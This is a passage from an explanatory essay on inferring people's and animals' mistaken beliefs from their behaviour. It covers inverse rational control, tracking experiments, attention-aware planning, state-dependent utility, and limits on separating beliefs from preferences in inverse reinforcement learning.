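- **Adaptivity (1/η)** is how willing the agent is to let new evidence change its beliefs. An agent with low adaptivity treats a surprising change of belief as a cost.

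Suppose a doctor has equal reason to think that a test is 60%, 70% or 80% accurate, and could expect 2, 4 or 6 points respectively. A neutral doctor would act on the average accuracy of 70%. An optimistic doctor favours the possibility that the test is good. If β is 2, she gives the three possibilities weights of 9%, 24% and 67%, which raises the average to 76%, so she reads too much into each result.

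Jarrett and colleagues simulated a test that was 70% accurate for both healthy and sick patients. Doctors lost one point for each test and 36 for a wrong diagnosis, and gained 10 for a correct one. A doctor with no biases would usually diagnose the disease after three positive results, when she was 93% sure. Two biased doctors diagnosed it after only two positive results. One was too optimistic about the test. For example, a doctor who thought it was 80% accurate would be 94% sure after two positives. The other interpreted the evidence correctly and was only 84% sure, but stopped anyway because she had low adaptivity.

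A conventional analysis, which assumed that both doctors had accurate beliefs and chose well, could not distinguish between them. It estimated that the optimist considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and that the ratio for the other doctor was 2.6. The true ratio was 3.6 for both. Inverse bounded rational control correctly attributed one doctor's early diagnoses to optimism and the other's to low adaptivity. A hospital could use this distinction, because better information about the test might help the optimist but would not help a doctor who already understood it.

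The method could make this distinction because the researchers knew what the doctors wanted. With real doctors, a wrong assumption about their values could distort the estimate of their beliefs. Suppose a doctor considers a wrong diagnosis only 2.7 times as bad as a correct one is good. A researcher who fixed the figure at 3.6 might mistake her for an optimist.

Jarrett and colleagues recommend checking that a fitted model still predicts the agent's actions. On the Alzheimer's records, inverse bounded rational control had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for INTERPOLE. This check can show that a standard fits the doctors badly, but it can't establish that the standard is right, because models with different beliefs and values may predict the same actions.

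For the same patients, the method estimated β at 3.86 overall, 602 for people with a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, 921 for women and 2,265 for people over 75. Optimism is 1/β, which is about 0.26 for all patients and below 0.002 for each of the three groups. Jarrett and colleagues concluded that clinicians were less optimistic about these higher-risk groups, and least optimistic about the oldest patients. But the clinicians appear practically neutral about all three groups, so the differences between them mean little. The estimates also depend on an assumed reward, which subtracts one point for a scan and adds 2.5 for becoming more than 90% sure of a diagnosis.

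In one respect, the real environment influences this method's estimates less than INTERPOLE's, because the method is fitted only to the agent's actions and not to test results. But the environment still affects the estimates. Measuring optimism requires a neutral view of the world to compare with the agent's, and for the Alzheimer's patients Jarrett and colleagues estimated that view from the same records.

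### Models that change with experience

In INTERPOLE, a doctor's model of the environment stays the same throughout the period of the records, even though doctors learn and medical knowledge changes. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) therefore tried to estimate how a decision-maker's beliefs change over time. They applied their method mainly to the allocation of livers for transplant.

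In their model, the person who allocates the livers has beliefs about how much each feature of a patient and an organ contributes to a good outcome. After each decision, she forms a view of how well it went and revises her beliefs. The researcher sees the features and the decision but not her view of the outcome, so he has to infer both that view and her beliefs. This makes the problem harder than INTERPOLE's, where the records contain every result the doctor used. One version of the method assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, while the other assumes only that her behaviour changes smoothly over time.

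A health authority could use such estimates to see whether a new guideline has changed what doctors pay attention to. If the guideline told doctors to consider two features and only one gained weight in their decisions, the authority would know which part to revise. *IBCB* (2024) develops a faster way to learn from a decision-maker's changing behaviour without seeing the rewards. It turns the task into a standard optimisation problem.

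*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) applies a similar idea to people who are learning to control an unfamiliar robot. They make mistakes at first, but fewer as they learn how the robot responds. The method estimates a person's initial beliefs and the rule by which those beliefs changed, using only the robot's states and the person's actions. Fitting a single fixed model to the whole session would average over beliefs that the person held at different times.

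All these methods are limited to the decisions the agent happened to face. Researchers who can set an agent's goals, as they can with some AI systems, can test its model more directly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers an agent that can succeed in two ways. It can take one opening action and then bring about a certain event at most k times in n attempts, or take a different opening action and bring the event about more than k times. Its opening action shows which outcome it thinks is more likely. By varying k, the researcher can find the probability that the agent's choices imply. For example, if the agent switches opening actions when k is about 30 and n is 100, it is acting as if each attempt has about a 30% chance of bringing about the event.

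The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at reaching such goals, the probabilities found this way match the real ones to within a limited error. That result would not apply to the doctor who trusts her test too much, because her false belief makes her worse at reaching her goals. But a researcher could still use the same kind of question to learn what she believes. For instance, the researcher could offer her a prize for correctly guessing whether more than 30 of the next 100 sick patients will test negative.

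## What have experiments found when people and animals are allowed a mistaken model?

INTERPOLE can describe doctors who choose badly given their beliefs. Many researchers who study perception and movement instead assume that an agent is subjectively rational, so when it does badly they look for errors in its model of the task. Once they specify the agent's model and rewards, they can calculate its policy rather than estimate it separately.

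### Two boxes of food

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, worked out how to do this for an animal that looks for food in two boxes. At each time step, an empty box may fill and a full one may empty. A colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it holds food. The animal can press a button to open the box in front of it, walk towards the other box, or rest in between. It gains 1 point for food and loses 0.3 for pressing the button.

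Their test subject was a simulated agent with mistaken beliefs about the boxes. The first box, when empty, really had a 15% chance of filling at each step and, when full, a 5% chance of emptying. The agent thought that these chances were 20% and 10%. It made similar mistakes about the second box, and thought the colours a little more informative than they were. If the agent has just emptied the first box and takes no notice of the colours, its belief develops like this:

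| Steps since the box was emptied | Correct probability of food | The agent's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 67% | 65% |

A press has a positive expected net reward if food is more than 30% likely. An agent that considered only the next press would therefore open the box after two steps, whereas a well-informed agent would wait for a third.

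Inverse rational control works back from such behaviour to the beliefs behind it:

1. List the quantities that the agent might have wrong, such as how fast the boxes fill, and those that describe its preferences, such as the cost of a press. Each combination of values, θ, describes one possible agent.
2. For a given θ, find the best action at every belief.
3. Go through the agent's record, work out what an agent with that θ would have believed at each step, and calculate how probable its actions would have been.
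4. Repeat for other values of θ, and choose the one under which the recorded actions are most probable.

Wu and colleagues allowed for some randomness in the third step, because otherwise a single odd action would rule out a value of θ. In their simulation, an action worth 0.2 points more than another was 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

With 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the estimates came close to the agent's real beliefs and costs. A second agent built from the estimates pressed, travelled and rested about as often as the first. But some of the remaining errors offset each other. The second agent expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the first did, which would have made it press more, but it also had a higher cost of pressing, which made it press less.

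Real monkeys respond to the same features of a foraging task. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, a 2026 study of three macaques, found that their foraging depended on timing, uncertainty and the cost of acting, as well as on how often food appeared. This supports including these factors in a model, but it doesn't show that the monkeys were wrong about them.

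### Catching fireflies

Steering towards a goal is harder to analyse than choosing between two boxes, because position and speed can take any value. Kwon and colleagues extended inverse rational control to a task in which a target called a firefly flashes briefly on the ground of a virtual world. The agent earns a reward by steering to where the firefly appeared and stopping close enough to that spot. There are no landmarks, so the agent must use the apparent motion of the ground's texture to judge how far it has travelled.

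Solving this task separately for every θ would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained one neural network on simulated trials, each with a new θ, and gave it both θ and the agent's belief as inputs. After training, the network could output a nearly optimal action for any belief under any θ in the family.

They also had to deal with observations that nobody but the agent has. An experimenter knows where an animal is, but not what its noisy senses tell it. The method therefore samples many sequences of observations that the animal might have had, and looks for the θ that maximises the average of

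Σₜ [ln O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)]

The first term measures how likely an animal with that θ would be to observe o in state s. The second measures how likely it would then be to act as it did under its policy π. The true dynamics of the world, φ, affect where the animal goes but can be left out of the search, because they don't depend on what it believes.

The method accurately recovered the parameters of simulated agents from 500 trials, but those agents came from the same family that the method searches. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) point out in an earlier version of the paper that the best-fitting agent is rational by construction, so finding one does not show that a real animal is rational. If a monkey misses the firefly because it is distracted, the method will still return whichever false beliefs and costs come nearest to reproducing the miss. Nicoletti and Celani (2026),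 in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, describe rats and mice by a small number of internal states and the rules for moving between them. This requires neither a list of possible worlds nor knowledge of the environment, but the states need not be beliefs about anything.

In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) fitted a model to real monkeys' behaviour. In the fitted model, the monkey changed how much weight it gave to what it saw when the controls behaved unexpectedly. It also valued fireflies straight ahead more than those to the side, which is a preference rather than a belief.

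In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to 14 autistic people and 25 others. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. In the fitted models, they underestimated how fast they were turning and were less reluctant to move the joystick. Someone who underestimates her turning speed will keep turning for too long, which would help explain the curves.

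No single quantity clearly separated the two groups, so Chen and colleagues used the combination of quantities that separated them best. The belief about turning contributed most to this combination. With eight quantities and only 39 people, some combination would partly separate the groups even if they did not differ, so the result needs a test on new participants.

Other research suggests that people and monkeys steer using mistaken models. According to *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, people rely more on an expectation of slow speeds when the ground has little texture to show their real speed. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied monkeys that moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*. A mismatch between the monkeys'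 internal models and the actual interface explained roughly 65% of their movement errors, although this estimate came from neural activity rather than behaviour alone.

### When effort looks like poor eyesight

Psychologists usually measure how precisely someone sees by asking for hundreds of separate judgements. A quicker method is to have them follow a moving target for a few minutes. In 2015, Kathryn Bonnen and colleagues had participants use a computer mouse to track a blurry blob that moved at random. They treated the position of the mouse as an ideal observer's estimate of where the blob was. The results correlated well with the traditional measurements but made people's vision look much less precise.

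*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalysed these data to find out why. It compared four models, each containing the previous one as a special case.

| Model | What it adds | Quantities it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Noisy vision, with a correct model of how the target moves | Noise in seeing the target |
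| Optimal actor | A hand that has to move the cursor | Noise in seeing the cursor, and variability of movement |
| Bounded actor | Effort | Cost of moving |
| Subjective actor | A possibly wrong model of the target | Believed size of the target's random steps, and believed changes in its velocity |

The bounded and subjective actors both try to keep this total low:

Σₜ [(distance from target to cursor)² + c × (size of movement)²]

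The first part is what the experimenter asks for. The second is the person's own effort, which may be physical or mental. A higher c makes her move less and lag further behind.

This can look like poor vision. Suppose someone sees the target perfectly but, to save effort, closes only half the gap between her cursor and the target at each time step. An ideal observer also moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new glimpse, because the glimpse may be wrong. It would move halfway if the typical error in a glimpse were about 1.4 times the distance the target typically moves in a time step. A researcher who treats her cursor position as an ideal observer's estimate will therefore conclude from her lag that she sees badly.

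False beliefs can do the same. How far an ideal observer moves its estimate depends on the size of the target's steps relative to the error in a glimpse. Someone who thinks the steps are half their real size will therefore lag as much as someone with correct beliefs and twice the error. If a researcher assumes that this person knows the true step size, he will estimate the person's error at twice its real value. If the person thinks the steps are larger than they are, the researcher will underestimate the error.

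Straub and Rothkopf checked this with simulated people whose movements took effort and were variable. The ideal observer and the optimal actor both overestimated the noise in vision, the ideal observer by more. The estimates from the bounded and subjective actors were scattered around the true value, although each model was most accurate for data it had generated itself. In these simulations, leaving out effort and movement variability caused most of the error in the estimates, and leaving out false beliefs caused less.

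For the three people who tracked the blobs, the subjective actor brought the estimates closer to the traditional ones:

| | Ideal observer | Subjective actor |
|---|---|---|
| Noise estimated from tracking, divided by the traditional estimate (five clearer targets) | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| The same for the faintest target | 5.87 | 4.40 |
| Correlation between the model's and the person's timing of responses | 0.61 | 0.86 |

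A ratio of 1 would mean the two measurements agreed. For the clearer targets, the subjective actor removed a little over two-fifths of the excess, so most of it remains unexplained. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people might give up on the faintest target even though they can still see it, or that the visual system might combine information over longer periods when contrast is low. They also note that traditional methods often give different results.

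The fitted beliefs were wrong in different ways. Two of the three participants seemed to assume that the target had a velocity, so that a target moving left would tend to keep moving left, when in fact each step was independent of the last. Someone who assumes a velocity will sometimes overshoot the target and have to come back. The participants also differed in how large they thought the random steps were.

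Straub and Rothkopf compared the models by estimating how well each would predict new data, adjusting for the extra parameters in the larger models. They did the same for two other published experiments.

| Task | Participants | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Following a blob with a mouse | 3 people | Subjective actor for all 3 |
| Following a target with a finger | 3 people | Subjective actor for 2, bounded actor for 1 |
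| Following a moving pattern with the eyes | 1 person, 2 macaques and a marmoset | Subjective actor |

In the first experiment, the subjective actor received over 98% of the weight in the model comparison for each person, and the ideal observer received almost none. These margins may be too large, because the models treat the noise as independent from frame to frame, at 60 frames a second, but that need not change the ranking. In the finger-tracking experiment, the researchers also fitted the models to data from four target speeds and predicted behaviour at the fifth, and the subjective actor again did best overall. The bounded actor described one person better, which is useful evidence that the method does not find false beliefs in everyone.

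### Learning the wrong rule

In the tracking models, people can be wrong about a number, such as the size of the target's steps. People can also be wrong about the kind of rule they face. Török and colleagues studied this with a task in which a stimulus appears at one of four places on a screen and participants press the matching key as fast as they can. Without telling the 25 participants, the researchers made the place follow a fixed sequence of four on every other trial and chose it at random on the trials in between.

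The place of one stimulus says nothing about the next, because either the next one is random or the present one was. What helps is the stimulus before that. Someone who doesn't know whether the next trial belongs to the sequence, but knows the sequence, can predict the next place with probability

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%

by looking two trials back. An ideal observer also works out which trials are random, and so does even better.

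People respond faster to what they expect, so Török and colleagues used response times to infer each participant's model. They described the model as a set of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the four places and for moving to the other states, and let the data determine the number of states. The true rule needs eight states, but the method can also represent a simpler, mistaken rule in which each place depends only on the one before.

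On the first day, the ideal observer did not predict participants' response times at all, while the mistaken rule predicted them about as well as the flexible model. Participants apparently began by expecting each stimulus to depend on the one before, as events in everyday life often do. Over eight days, most moved towards the true rule at different rates. One had a partly correct model by the second day and a nearly correct one by the eighth. Another was still following the mistaken rule after about 17,000 trials, with responses that fitted it better as the days went by. On the eighth day, the individual model still predicted response times better than the ideal observer for 24 of the 25 participants.

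A flexible model might fit best simply because it can fit almost anything, so Török and colleagues also tested whether the model, once fitted to response times on correct trials, could predict mistakes. The table shows how often the stimulus that appeared was the one each model had ranked most likely. Guessing would give 25%.

| | Trials with the right key | Trials with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
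| Individual model | 46% | 18% |
| Ideal observer | 64% | 32% |

On trials where people responded incorrectly, the ideal observer model still predicted the correct stimulus more often than chance, but the models inferred for each person did not. These individual models also distinguished correct responses from errors better. When people pressed the wrong key, it tended to be one that their inferred model favoured. A model that only fitted quirks in response times would be unlikely to predict this.

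### How much of the error is noise?

False beliefs explain a good deal of the behaviour in these experiments, but a researcher who allows for no other kind of error will mistake careless choices for the result of strange beliefs. Assuming an ideal observer led to a similar mistake, because it made the effects of effort look like poor eyesight.

Acerbi and colleagues tried to separate the two in the experiment where people guessed which of a hundred dots was the target. Each participant completed about 1,200 trials, and the researchers fitted 24 models to each person's answers. All the models allowed for mistaken beliefs about how reliable the cues were. They differed in whether the participant judged the pattern of dots imprecisely, whether she misperceived the cue, whether she occasionally answered without using it, and whether she chose partly at random or always chose the best answer given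 her beliefs.

To represent random choice, they raised each answer's probability to a power and assumed that participants choose in proportion to the results. Suppose a participant thinks one answer is 70% likely and the other 30%. She picks the first answer 70% of the time if the power is 1, and 84% of the time if it is 2, since 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. If the power is very large, she almost always picks it.

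The best model for most people combined imprecise judgement of the dots, a partly random choice and occasional lapses. Models in which participants always did what was best by their own beliefs did substantially worse, even though they allowed those beliefs to be wrong. Models in which participants chose exactly in proportion to belief, with a power of 1, did worse still. Most participants fell between these extremes, favouring the better answer without always choosing it.

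Acerbi and colleagues' best model did considerably worse when they gave it the true reliability of the cues. Participants therefore had a mistaken model as well as noisy judgement, even though they saw the prior on screen in every trial and had trained with full feedback. Studies that assume strictly rational choice are likely to overstate how wrong people's beliefs are. Wu and colleagues partly guard against this by allowing for randomness, and Straub and Rothkopf by allowing for variable movements.

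### Washing again

Rigoux and colleagues started with beliefs rather than fitting them to behaviour. They gave simulated cooks many combinations of false beliefs and looked at which cooks washed or checked their hands repeatedly. They then compared 5,000 compulsive cooks with 5,000 others, and cooks in both groups did what was best according to their own beliefs.

On average, the compulsive agents underestimated the chance that a wash would work by 37 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the others. A single wash therefore changed their belief about whether their hands were clean by an average of 0.37, compared with 0.64 for the others. They also waited until they were surer their hands were clean before cooking (87.5% against 75%). Rigoux and colleagues trace both the doubt and the perfectionism to distrust of washing, although an observer might describe such a cook as a perfectionist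 who can't tolerate doubt. Whether an agent mainly washed or mainly checked depended on which it found less burdensome.

The claim that only the belief about washing mattered is weaker. The compulsive agents also exaggerated how bad it would be to make their guests ill. They differed from the other group by 0.87 standard deviations on this belief, compared with 1.17 on the belief about washing. The smaller difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance, but that is not a good reason to dismiss a difference this large, particularly as they could simulate as many agents as they liked.

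The better evidence comes from agents with just one false belief. Those that doubted that washing worked became compulsive, and the stronger their doubt, the longer their episodes lasted. Those that only overestimated the danger sometimes washed again, but stopped after one or two repetitions.

This shows that the false belief would be enough to produce compulsive washing, not that real patients have it. The simulation also suggests why such a belief might last. The other agents always cooked straight after washing, so a good dinner directly followed a single wash. The compulsive agents cooked straight after washing only 26% of the time, and otherwise washed or checked again first. Like the driver who never crosses the bridge, they seldom got to see the result of trusting a single wash.

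### Leaving things out to save attention

The mistaken models described so far came from bad luck, poor evidence or habit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) considers people who simplify their model of a situation because their attention is limited. For example, a driver who wants to overtake needs to think about the car in front and any car in the next lane, but she can ignore a car parked at the roadside because thinking about it would take effort without improving her plan.

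In their model, a driver chooses which objects to include in her picture and then plans as if nothing else were there. The value of a picture C is

value(C) = expected reward from acting on C − number of objects in C

A driver usually picks a valuable picture, but she may be biased towards or against noticing certain things. Suppose that ignoring a patch of ice would lose her 5 points on average, because she might slide into a traffic cone. Attending to it loses her only 1, so she will normally include the ice in her picture. If she has a bias against noticing ice that works like losing 10 extra points for attending to it, she will normally leave it out. But if the ice is next to parked cars, so that ignoring it would lose her 30 points, she will include it despite her bias.

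Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers like this on a small grid with two patches of ice. A driver with no bias avoided both patches. One with a moderate bias drove over the first but not the second, and one with a strong bias drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a driver has noticed everything, so a researcher using it would have to explain the third driver's route by what she wants, and might conclude that she cares little about avoiding a crash.

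Attention-aware inverse planning instead estimates the biases. For each picture a driver might have had, it calculates the probability that she would choose that picture and then drive as she did. It adds up these probabilities and finds the biases that make the total largest. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 trips each. They recovered biases about traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car is so serious that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, and the bias therefore has little effect on how they drive. They also applied the method to simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo.

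On this account, a driver can have a good reason to hold a false model. But the expected reward in the formula is what she would really get by acting on that model, given everything on the road, including what the model leaves out. She would have to know what difference something makes to choose well whether to ignore it, so the account assumes she has accurate knowledge when she chooses a model, though not when she plans with it.

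Experience could supply some of that knowledge. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who has driven for years in North Dakota will have learned to look out for ice, while someone from southern California may have learned to ignore it. Ignoring ice saves the Californian attention at home, where ice almost never matters, but becomes dangerous when she visits North Dakota in January.

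## Can beliefs be told apart from preferences?

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may have overlooked it, or she may not care much about crashing. Either explanation fits what she did. Several founders of decision theory hoped that such questions could be settled from a person's choices alone, given enough of them.

### Betting on the weather

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed to work out people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather have £50 if Saturday is wet than £50 if it is dry presumably thinks that rain is more likely than not. In 1954 Leonard Savage developed this idea into a theorem about choices between acts. An act gives an outcome for every possible state of the world, such as £50 if Saturday is wet and nothing if it is dry. Savage listed conditions that a person's choices should meet, including these:

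- She can rank all acts consistently, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome doesn't affect her choice between them.
- She ranks outcomes in the same order in every state.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

If she meets all the conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising

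Σₛ p(s) u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, p(s) is her probability for that state, and u is her utility. Savage proved that only one set of probabilities fits her choices, and that only one utility function does, apart from the choice of zero and unit (as with Celsius and Fahrenheit).

The agent's probabilities are unique only if an outcome is worth the same to her in every state, as *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains in detail. Suppose a market trader is equally happy with a bet that pays £50 if Saturday is wet and one that pays £50 if it is dry. We would normally conclude she thinks rain is 50% likely. But her stall takes very little money on wet days, so £50 might be worth twice as much to her then. If so, she must think rain is only half as likely as dry weather.

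| | Wet: probability × value of £50 | Dry: probability × value of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| £50 is worth the same in any weather | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| £50 is worth twice as much if wet | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 |

The two accounts agree about every bet on the weather, whatever the prizes. In general, for any other probabilities q that give every state some chance,

p(s) u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] u(x)

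so a researcher can replace p with q and make up for it by changing how much each outcome is worth in each state.

Savage's conditions don't prevent this. They exclude someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream only when it rains, because her ranking changes with the weather. The trader prefers £50 to £20 on any day, so she meets the conditions under both accounts. Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls the constant value of outcomes a "convention" that the axioms do not imply.

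Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that two currencies can't both have a constant value if their exchange rate depends on the state. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if the government wins an election and half a euro if it loses. A voter is equally happy to bet a given number of dollars on either result. Two researchers try to infer her beliefs, each assuming that the currency they pay in has a constant value. The one who pays in dollars will conclude that she thinks each result is 50% likely. The one who pays in euros will find that she prefers to bet on a defeat, since a euro will then buy two dollars, and will conclude that she thinks a defeat is 67% likely.

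The doctor's case is harder still, because Savage's convention can't apply to her. The reward R(s, a) in a POMDP can depend on the state, and hers must, since clearing a patient is good if he is healthy and bad if he is sick. If we double both the odds she gives to the patient being healthy and how much she minds missing a disease, she will make the same choice.

People reveal more when they can influence the event. Suppose a salesman earns one amount if he meets his target and another if he misses it. If we adjust the two amounts until he no longer tries to affect the result, they must be worth the same to him. By repeating this with other amounts, we can learn how the value of money to him depends on the result, and his bets will then reveal his probabilities. Jacques Drèze argued that only this kind of influence lets us identify beliefs from choices. Baccelli disagrees, at least for people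 who do not maximise expected utility, but Drèze's method does not work for the trader, who cannot influence the rain.

### Twenty-two unknowns and three numbers

Choices over time raise the same problem on a larger scale. A researcher with perfect records knows how often the agent takes each action in each state. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns behind them as

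1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

The first is the agent's patience, meaning how much it values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The second term counts its rewards, if the researcher already knows the reward for one action in each state. The third counts the transition probabilities it believes in. With three states and two actions, there are 1 + 3 + 18 = 22 unknowns and only three numbers to determine them. (The count is slightly too high, since the probabilities of the three possible next states must add up to one. That leaves 12 free beliefs instead of 18, and 16 unknowns in all.)

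The strong assumption of rational expectations removes all the beliefs from this list. If the researcher also assumes a figure for patience, he has three numbers and three unknown rewards, so he can solve for the rewards exactly. But he could do this just as easily with other beliefs, so he can't use the agent's choices to check whether the beliefs he assumed are correct.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit an agent's choices. It applies to an agent that chooses somewhat randomly. If one extra point of value makes an action 2.7 times as likely, the rewards are

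R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, β is its patience, and v(s) is how much it values being in state s, counting everything it expects to follow. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, the formula gives a reward that leads to exactly the observed choices. This is because we could add reward for entering a state and subtract the equivalent amount for leaving it, without giving the agent any reason to behave differently.

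T stands for the true transition probabilities, but the algebra works with any others, so a researcher can find rewards to go with any beliefs.

The driver with a choice between a bridge and a detour shows what this means in practice. Suppose she takes the detour on 73% of days, which makes it worth one point more to her than the bridge, and that she counts three minutes of driving as one point. The detour takes 25 minutes. The bridge takes 20, plus another 40 when it is closed. All of these explanations fit her choices equally well:

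| How often she thinks the bridge is closed | How she must feel about the bridge |
|---|---|
| 1% of days (the true figure) | Would drive 7.6 extra minutes to avoid it |
| 10% | Would drive 4 extra minutes to avoid it |
| 20% | Has no feelings about it |
| 30% | Would drive 4 extra minutes to use it |

More days of the same commute would measure the 73% more precisely, but would not favour any row of the table.

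### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, does not help separate an agent's beliefs from its preferences. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which covers everything that leads from the reward to the action, including beliefs, reasoning and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

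They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By this measure, some useless explanations are among the simplest. For the doctor, they would be:

- She values nothing, and follows her routine regardless.
- She values following her routine for its own sake, and does it perfectly.
- She hates following her routine, and always does what she hates most.

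A program for any of these explanations needs a description of the routine and a few extra lines. None can be much shorter, because every correct explanation has to produce the same routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation we would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, but they prove the rest, assuming a programming language that can express operations such as reversing a reward in a few lines.

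More worryingly, if we reverse both the reward and the planner in the correct explanation, we get another explanation that is about as simple. It describes an agent that wants the opposite of what the real agent wants and reliably fails to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. A system that adopted the reversed explanation could end up working against the people it was meant to help.

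Assuming that the agent is subjectively rational would exclude agents that reliably fail, but it would not exclude a second doctor who wants to clear sick patients and thinks that a negative result is a sign of disease. If she believes that 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones test negative, then after two negatives she is 94% sure that her patient is sick, and she clears him. She acts like the original doctor in every case, and describing her takes no more numbers than describing the original.

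Nobody would take this explanation seriously, because we know what doctors learn at medical school and what they generally want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions" and argue that we can't infer them from observed behaviour alone. People agree fairly well about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions. Inference is therefore still possible, but researchers need to state their assumptions.

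The proposed solutions rely on such assumptions. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, an early response that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a near-rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Other researchers explain biases as good uses of limited mental resources in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is very hard in practice and assumes that our goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The standard that Jarrett and colleagues fix before estimating a doctor's biases is another such assumption.

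### What mixed results reveal about the doctor

The doctor with the imperfect test clears patients after two negative results. She may think only 20% of sick patients test negative and want to be 90% sure that a patient is healthy. Or she may know the real figure is 40% and want to be 75% sure. She would act the same way in either case as long as all the results are negative.

A positive result separates the two doctors. The doctor with correct beliefs divides the odds of health by three after a positive result and doubles them after each negative one, while the mistaken doctor divides them by four after a positive result and multiplies them by four after each negative one.

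| Results so far | Correct beliefs, 75% threshold | Mistaken beliefs, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 negative | 80%: clears | 94%: clears |
| 1 positive, 2 negative | 57%: tests again | 80%: tests again |
| 1 positive, 3 negative | 73%: tests again | 94%: clears |
| 1 positive, 4 negative | 84%: clears | already cleared |

One such patient would not rule out correct beliefs, because the researcher could assume a lower threshold. A doctor with correct beliefs and a 70% threshold, like the mistaken doctor, clears a patient after one positive and three negatives. Their decisions differ only after a second positive result, when she needs five negatives and the mistaken doctor needs four. No threshold between 67% and 80% would make a doctor with correct beliefs match the mistaken doctor in all these cases, and a threshold outside that range would not fit the mistaken doctor's decisions when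 all the results are negative.

So her records could show that she is wrong about the test, but not what she believes instead. Under her mistaken model, a positive result cancels a negative one, and she clears a patient once the negatives lead by two. A third doctor might think that two-thirds of healthy patients and one-third of sick ones test negative, and want to be 75% sure that a patient is healthy before clearing them. For her, each negative doubles the odds of health and each positive halves them, so she too clears a patient once the negatives lead by two. One of these doctors trusts the test far more than the other and is far more cautious. But they would make the same decision after every possible sequence of results, so we could not tell them apart from their decisions at this clinic, however many patients they saw.

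### Changing what the agent faces

If both doctors moved to a clinic where they knew that 80% of patients were healthy, the third doctor would clear patients without testing them, because she needs to be only 75% sure. The doctor with the 90% threshold would still test each patient at least once. The move works because it changes their starting beliefs in a known way without changing their opinion of the test.

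Cao and colleagues prove a more general result about rewards. If two agents have the same rewards but differ in patience or environment, and the difference affects their choices in enough ways, only one reward function fits both agents, apart from a constant added to every reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a method for a researcher who can observe the agent in any environment he likes. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

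Cao and colleagues' proof assumes that each agent knows how its own environment works. If the researcher has to estimate the agent's beliefs from scratch each time, a new environment with three states and two actions adds 12 unknowns but only three observations, which leaves him worse off. Uncertainty about patience alone can also make rewards hard to identify. In a small test problem, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer one reward function from two experts whose patience was unknown. For every pair of patience values tried, some reward reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

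It is therefore best to change something the agent clearly knows about and leave the disputed belief unchanged. Suppose roadworks double the delay when the bridge is closed, from 40 minutes to 80, and signs tell every driver. If the driver takes the detour because she thinks the bridge is closed one day in five, the extra delay matters a lot to her, and she will now take the detour on 98% of days. If she knows the bridge is closed one day in a hundred but dislikes using it, she will take the detour on 76% of days, hardly more than before. We could then tell from her new choices which row of the table describes her.

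### What tennis players believe about their serves

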